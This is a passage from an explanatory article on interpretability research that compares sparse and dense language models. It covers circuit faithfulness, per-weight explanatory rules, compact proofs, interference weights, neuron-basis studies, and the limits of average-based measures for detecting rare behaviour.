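| Match the gender of the first name | him | him |
| Choose the opposite gender to the second name | him | her |

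The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits from these 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both names had the same gender, so they followed the second rule, and searches that differed only in their starting points led to opposite explanations of the same model.

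Including pairs of the same gender in the search would rule out the second rule here. For a less familiar task, though, a researcher might not know which alternatives to rule out.

### Possible repairs

Some of the trouble may come from a normalisation step, which divides a token's channels by their overall size. Deleting most of the model can shrink that size, so a smaller contribution can end up larger after the division. Suppose the complete model contributes 1 towards the right answer and the overall size is 10, which gives 0.1. A circuit that contributes only 0.2, but has an overall size of 0.5, gives 0.4.

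Drori prevented this by using the complete model's sizes in the circuit. The circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, they behaved more like the complete model when it had 3,072 channels, but less like it when it had 1,024. This surprised Drori, who suggests that the search settings may have been lucky in one case and unlucky in the other. Zhang also limited this effect when comparing circuits in vision transformers.

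Drori thinks that using averages instead of zeros may also give more faithful circuits, but they would have around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The experiments therefore do not directly refute the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used averages, trained larger models and confirmed two of the mistakes predicted for the bracket counter. However, the experiments weaken the argument that deleting parts of a model is unlikely to make a circuit look more faithful than it is.

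A reply to Drori's post proposed a more thorough repair, based on similar problems in another method. An adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete, so as to make the loss as high as possible. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 1, and two nodes outside it contribute +2 and −2. The circuit passes if both are deleted, because the lead stays at 1, but fails if only the first is deleted, because the lead falls to −1. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit random noise in individual prompts and make faithful circuits fail too.

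Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, had built this kind of test into a method for dense models. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and requires that only a few pieces matter for any given input. The output should barely change when an adversary removes the others, wholly or partly and in any combination. They applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights and used the result to edit how the model predicts emotions. Because that model was dense, the work doesn't show whether the circuits in sparse models would still be 16 times smaller under the stricter test.

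Drori faults the search for circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. A better search might find faithful circuits in the same models, and those circuits might still be smaller than the ones in dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the search by examining individual weights.

### Sparse connections without sparse training

OpenAI suggested extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the cost of training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing each dense matrix with the product of two sparse ones. Intermediate units connect the two sparse matrices. Each unit reads from a few inputs, writes to a few outputs, and serves as a node in a circuit.

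They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, reducing the number of nonzero weights in them from about 85 million to 26.8 million. They compared the result with a model trained from scratch, as Gao and colleagues do, with a limit on how many weights can be nonzero.

| | Converted from a dense model | Trained sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
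| Tokens used | 21 million | 2.9 billion |
| Loss on new text | 3.44 | 3.45 |

Converting GPT-2 took less than 1% as many tokens as training the sparse-trained model, not counting GPT-2's original training. Yan and colleagues looked for circuits in both models on four tasks. On two tasks, the models needed similar numbers of edges. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly affected its performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the task. The converted model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

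This comparison is not a fair test of the models in which Gao and colleagues found their clearest circuits. About 32% of the weights were nonzero instead of 0.1%, the signals were not sparse, and Yan and colleagues chose nodes by ranking them with gradients, which Gao and colleagues had found much worse than using learned masks. But the comparison does show that a model trained under a sparsity limit can still yield circuits that fail a basic test.

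Factoring a matrix does not by itself make circuits small. Yan and colleagues also split one GPT-2 matrix into two dense factors that reproduced it exactly, and the resulting circuits needed more edges than those from the sparse version. They got similarly small circuits from one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. With 27 billion weights, this model is far larger than any that Gao and colleagues trained, but all its other matrices stayed dense.

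## How many weights still need an explanation

A network that generalises well with 50,000 nonzero weights leaves 50,000 things to understand only if the zero weights need no explanation, people can explain each nonzero weight separately, and a weight is a sensible unit of explanation. The sparse network must also be the one people want to understand, or work in the same way as that network. Several studies have put numbers on these assumptions. If one fails, the remaining work may be much larger or much smaller than the nonzero count, depending on which one it is.

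### Writing a rule for one weight

Zero weights need no explanation, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether the nonzero ones can be explained individually. They randomly sampled nonzero feed-forward weights from four language models: the sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text.

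1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show another language model these places, with eight tokens of context on each side, and ask for a short Python rule that predicts when the weight matters. One such rule is "the current token is `import` or `from`".
3. Collect 100 candidate rules and keep the one with the best score.
4. Score that rule again on new text.

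The score combines two measurements. Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight works only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss).

The second measurement, called the inverse, uses the same formula but keeps the weight on only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose a weight's rule applies at digits, and removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the weight is on only at digits, the loss is 0.0001 above normal, so recovery is 90%. If it is on everywhere except at digits, the loss is 0.0008 above normal, so the inverse is 20%. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here, and a rule needs at least 0.75 to pass.

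Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject rules that cover more than half of the tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover everything without explaining anything. A rule that picked 40% of tokens at random would score about 0.4.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts only weights whose rules had a reliably high average score on ten further pieces of text.

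| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new text | Robust over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same text. They differ by about two to one on a single new text and by more than six to one on the stricter test.

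The abstract gives a different range for the share of weights with a single short description, 12% to 31%, and doesn't state which test produced it. The 12% falls between the values in the last two columns for the sparse story model, and the 31% falls between those for the Python model. The 31% is also close to the 20% to 30% that the introduction gives for weights with a large effect on the loss. The robust rates are the safer figures for nonzero weights in general.

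About 99% of the Python model's weights are zero. If the sampled rate held throughout the model, adding the robustly explained weights would raise that share only to 99.15%. With 50,000 nonzero weights, 42,500 would still have no robust rule.

Some of those weights may have a rule that the method cannot find. Most of the rules test a single token, and none tracks information across a long passage. One weight in the quotation circuit makes a closing mark less likely while a string is still open. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, but a rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. The choice of rule-writing model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models under study always ranked in the same order.

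Many of the unexplained weights also have little effect on their own. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 had a robust rule.

A rule of this kind predicts when a weight matters, such as at `import` and `from`, but it doesn't explain which predictions the weight changes there, or why.

### Weights that act together

One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise the neuron's signal at speech verbs, three lower it at verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The remaining four have narrower roles. This account is more detailed than "speech-verb detector", but it omits the other 66 weights, whose individual effects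 were too small to measure.

Weights can matter together even if removing any one of them has little effect. Suppose a neuron switches on when its inputs add up to more than 1, and two weights contribute 1.5 each. Removing either one leaves the neuron on, but removing both switches it off. A method that removes one weight at a time would therefore find no effect from either.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because large weights can cancel each other out. Explaining every weight separately is therefore not enough, and an explanation must also cover how the weights combine. One way to test whether it does is to try to prove something with it.

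### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention layer and, by the dimensions given in the paper, 8,320 weights. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

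The explanation is short. The attention layer gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. A measurement on all 151 models was consistent with this.

There are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. A good explanation of the model should allow a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that used the explanation to different degrees and assumed the worst about whatever the explanation left out. The table shows four of them, averaged over the models. "Unexplained numbers" are the quantities that someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour.

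| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Split the model into three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the fact that small numbers get little attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also replace the table of attention scores with a simple approximation | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

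The proof in the first row leaves far more numbers unexplained than the model has weights, because it treats the model as a list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The second proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on every such input that can be built from a given input, the structure of a single attention layer guarantees that it is right on the given input too. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points.

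The later proofs rely on more of the explanation and guarantee much less. The two-part account of attending and copying is correct as a summary, but it omits many small terms. A proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect. For example, if 1,000 omitted weights can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction, and the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.3. A proof must still allow for a shift of 10 unless it shows that the individual shifts cannot all go the same way.

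Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several matrices separately and then multiplied them. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

Proofs also test how faithful an explanation is to the model, which a readable diagram does not. Proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for models whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely. However, the guarantee also depends on the proof method. A cruder way of bounding sums lowers the guarantee in the third row from 70% to 35% for the same models and explanation.

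These transformers are dense and tiny. Zero weights should help with larger transformers, as they did with the digit classifiers, because each zero removes a term from the worst-case sum. But the remaining terms can still add up to a large total, even if there are few of them.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million links

So far, we have counted weights as they are stored. In a dense model, these are hard to interpret because each one connects units that have no clear meaning. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, rewrote a one-layer transformer as direct links between units that people can interpret: input tokens, positions in the text, output tokens and 4,096 features. The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the feed-forward layer using units that are each easier to interpret than a neuron.

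The original model has 2.9 million weights and passes everything through 256 channels. Each input token writes a number to every channel and each output token reads every channel, so the direct link between them is a sum of 256 products, one per channel. Every pair of units therefore has its own link. The link totals below count the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions as "inputs".

| Link | Calculation | Links |
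|---|---|---|
| Input to output, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to output, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, to set the attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
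| All | | 331.4 million |

Many of these links exist only because thousands of units share 256 channels. With three tokens and two channels, for example, the best arrangement points the tokens in three directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If each output token uses the same direction as the matching input token, every token has a link of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. Those six negative links may serve no purpose, but they are unavoidable with only two channels. Turner and colleagues call a link an interference weight if it is irrelevant to the model's behaviour or makes its predictions worse.

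In one real example, the largest direct link from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this link changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse, so a person who read the largest links first would start with a mistake.

To find the links that matter, Turner and colleagues estimate each one's effectiveness, or how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a link that leads straight to an output token, this is

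½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where w is the size of the link, s is how active its source is and p is the probability of the output token. It has the same form as the saliency in *Optimal Brain Damage*, ½hu². With the source fully active, a link of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, while a link of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has one of 0.08. The link to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best links from "IN".

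Removing the least effective links does little harm at first. The complete model's loss on new text is 3.38 nats, the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms.

| Links kept | Number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

With 1% of the links, about as many as the original model has weights, the loss was much worse.

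A link's effectiveness doesn't show whether it helps. Turner and colleagues defined a link's helpfulness as the rise in loss when they removed it, and measured this for a random sample of 7,765 links over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the links helped. Even if we count only links with a statistically clear benefit, the whole model has tens of millions of them.

Some links help far more than others. An estimated 2.4% of the links (about 8 million) account for 90% of the total help, and 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. Both counts exceed the 2.9 million weights at the start. These estimates add up effects measured one link at a time, so they may not predict what happens when many links disappear together.

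One feature shows that links can be misleading when examined separately. It is active at line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct links come from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on a token's position. A second set of links, through attention, almost exactly offsets this signal, leaving a nearly constant total. The links that control the feature are mostly negative, and these stop it from responding to other kinds of blank space.

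Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units, rather than concluding that the model is too complex to read. The same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words all raise the scores of the same 1,000 tokens that begin words. Describing this token by token takes a million links. With one unit for "end of word" and one for "start of word", it takes only 2,001 links, with 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two units and 1,000 out of the second. This leaves far less to explain, even though no weight has become zero.

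### Dense models that may already be readable

Using neurons as the unit also makes the count smaller, without any sparse training. Many researchers stopped analysing individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to apparently unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied them again in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion weights. They looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is".

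Faithfulness and completeness measure how much a set of neurons contributes to the model's lead, which is how far it scores the right verb above the wrong one. Faithfulness is the share of the normal lead that remains when every neuron outside the set is fixed at its average. Completeness is the share that remains when only the neurons in the set are fixed, so a lower value is better. Both shares are calculated after subtracting the lead that remains when every neuron is fixed. Suppose the lead is normally 4 and falls to 0 when every neuron is fixed. If it is 3.8 with only the neurons outside the set fixed, and 0.2 with only those in the set fixed, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

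About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron separately at each token, gave almost perfect values for both measures. Circuits built from the units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's signals into readable features, needed about as many. Earlier comparisons favoured the learned features partly because they used the outputs of the feed-forward layer, which already mix the neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and better estimates of each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

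Two other groups reached similar conclusions in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), treats a neuron's positive and negative signals separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on a different model.

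Much of what looks like a mixture of jobs in one neuron may be a single job that was gradually extended. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the 90% figure as a working hypothesis and warns that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak signals are included.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron activates did not mention John.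 A rule about when the neuron matters, like those for single weights, could easily miss that it has a simple effect in very different contexts.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons tend to represent related concepts. So each neuron may be easy to interpret even though the fact depends on how the neurons combine.

These results do not conflict with the rate of almost zero for single weights in dense models, because a neuron can have a clear function even if none of its weights does. But explaining neurons instead of weights leaves out a lot of detail. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, three for each of 4,096 channels, so 200 different neurons would have about 2.5 million. Someone who accepts "responds to plural subjects" as an explanation of a neuron can ignore its weights, but explaining how the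 neuron recognises a plural subject requires understanding them. The agreement circuits also leave the attention layers working normally, so they do not explain how information about the subject reaches the verb.

The number of neurons in use also grows with the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons at every token in a mixture-of-experts model, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share needed was 12% when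 inneratom-ai included the always-on expert and ranked all the neurons together.

A dense model may need 200 neurons for one question about grammar and hundreds of thousands to predict a token of ordinary text. There are ways to make a model easier to understand without sparse weights, but the neuron studies have not shown that a whole large model has few enough parts for people to understand.

### A sparse substitute for a dense model

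People mostly want to understand the dense models they use. Explaining a sparse model helps with this only if it works like the dense one, and similar loss does not show that it does.

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained existing models further with a penalty on attention between tokens. This removes attention connections, not weights. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its possible attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. A model with 7 billion weights used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections than before.

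A small example from the same work shows why this may not explain the original. Two models learned to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with the penalty. Both produced correct sums, but the ordinary model spread information about each digit over all the tokens, while the other used a small, readable circuit. That circuit explains the model trained with the penalty well, but it would be a wrong explanation of how the ordinary model adds.

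Methods that rewrite a dense model more directly also don't fully explain the original. The transcoder in Turner and colleagues' model does not reproduce the feed-forward layer exactly, so they add its errors back as a separate correction, which none of the 331 million links explain. Yan and colleagues compare methods only when the rewritten models' losses differ by at most 0.001, which makes the comparison fair. But they measure each circuit against the rewritten model that contains it, so a circuit could score perfectly and still describe something the original model does not do.

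Using the sparse model instead of the dense one would remove the problem. That may be practical for the models with sparse attention, which lost little performance. It is much harder for models with one weight in a thousand nonzero, because they need much more computation.

### Narrow questions and rare behaviour

Many useful questions concern only part of a network, and zero weights can settle some of them completely. If no path of nonzero weights leads from an input to an output, that input can never affect that output, and we can know this without understanding the rest of the network. The pruned iris network has no such path from the sepal measurements, so they cannot influence its output. A description of a dense neuron gives no such guarantee, because the neuron has some connection to nearly everything.

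Questions about what a network might do in unusual cases are harder to answer, because all the measures of importance above are averages over ordinary text, and a rare behaviour contributes almost nothing to an average. Suppose a set of links prevents a serious error that would otherwise occur once in a million tokens and raise the loss on that token by 5 nats. Those links lower the average loss by only 0.000005. Removing 70% of the links in Turner and colleagues' model raised the loss by about 0.01, as much as 2,000 separate errors of that kind would. If the error occurred once in ten million tokens, a single weight that controlled it would change the average loss by 0.0000005, which is below the level that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could measure reliably.

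Pruning tends to reduce accuracy on rare examples before common ones, and explanations may likewise miss rare cases first. Tigges and colleagues report that descriptions of neurons could be used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could pass nearly every test on ordinary text.

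testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects to the neuron studies on similar grounds. One of the original reasons for studying models' internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tested, so success on typical text is not enough.

An explanation that covers 90% of a model's measured performance can therefore be enough to show how it usually chooses a verb or closes a quotation. Ruling out a behaviour requires accounting for every nonzero weight that could contribute to it, including those that seem to do nothing. In a sparse model, the list of these weights is short enough to write down, but it can be much longer than the circuit. The simple bracket counter in Gao and colleagues' model has 1,500 edges to the rest of the network, and any of them might matter on an input nobody has tried.
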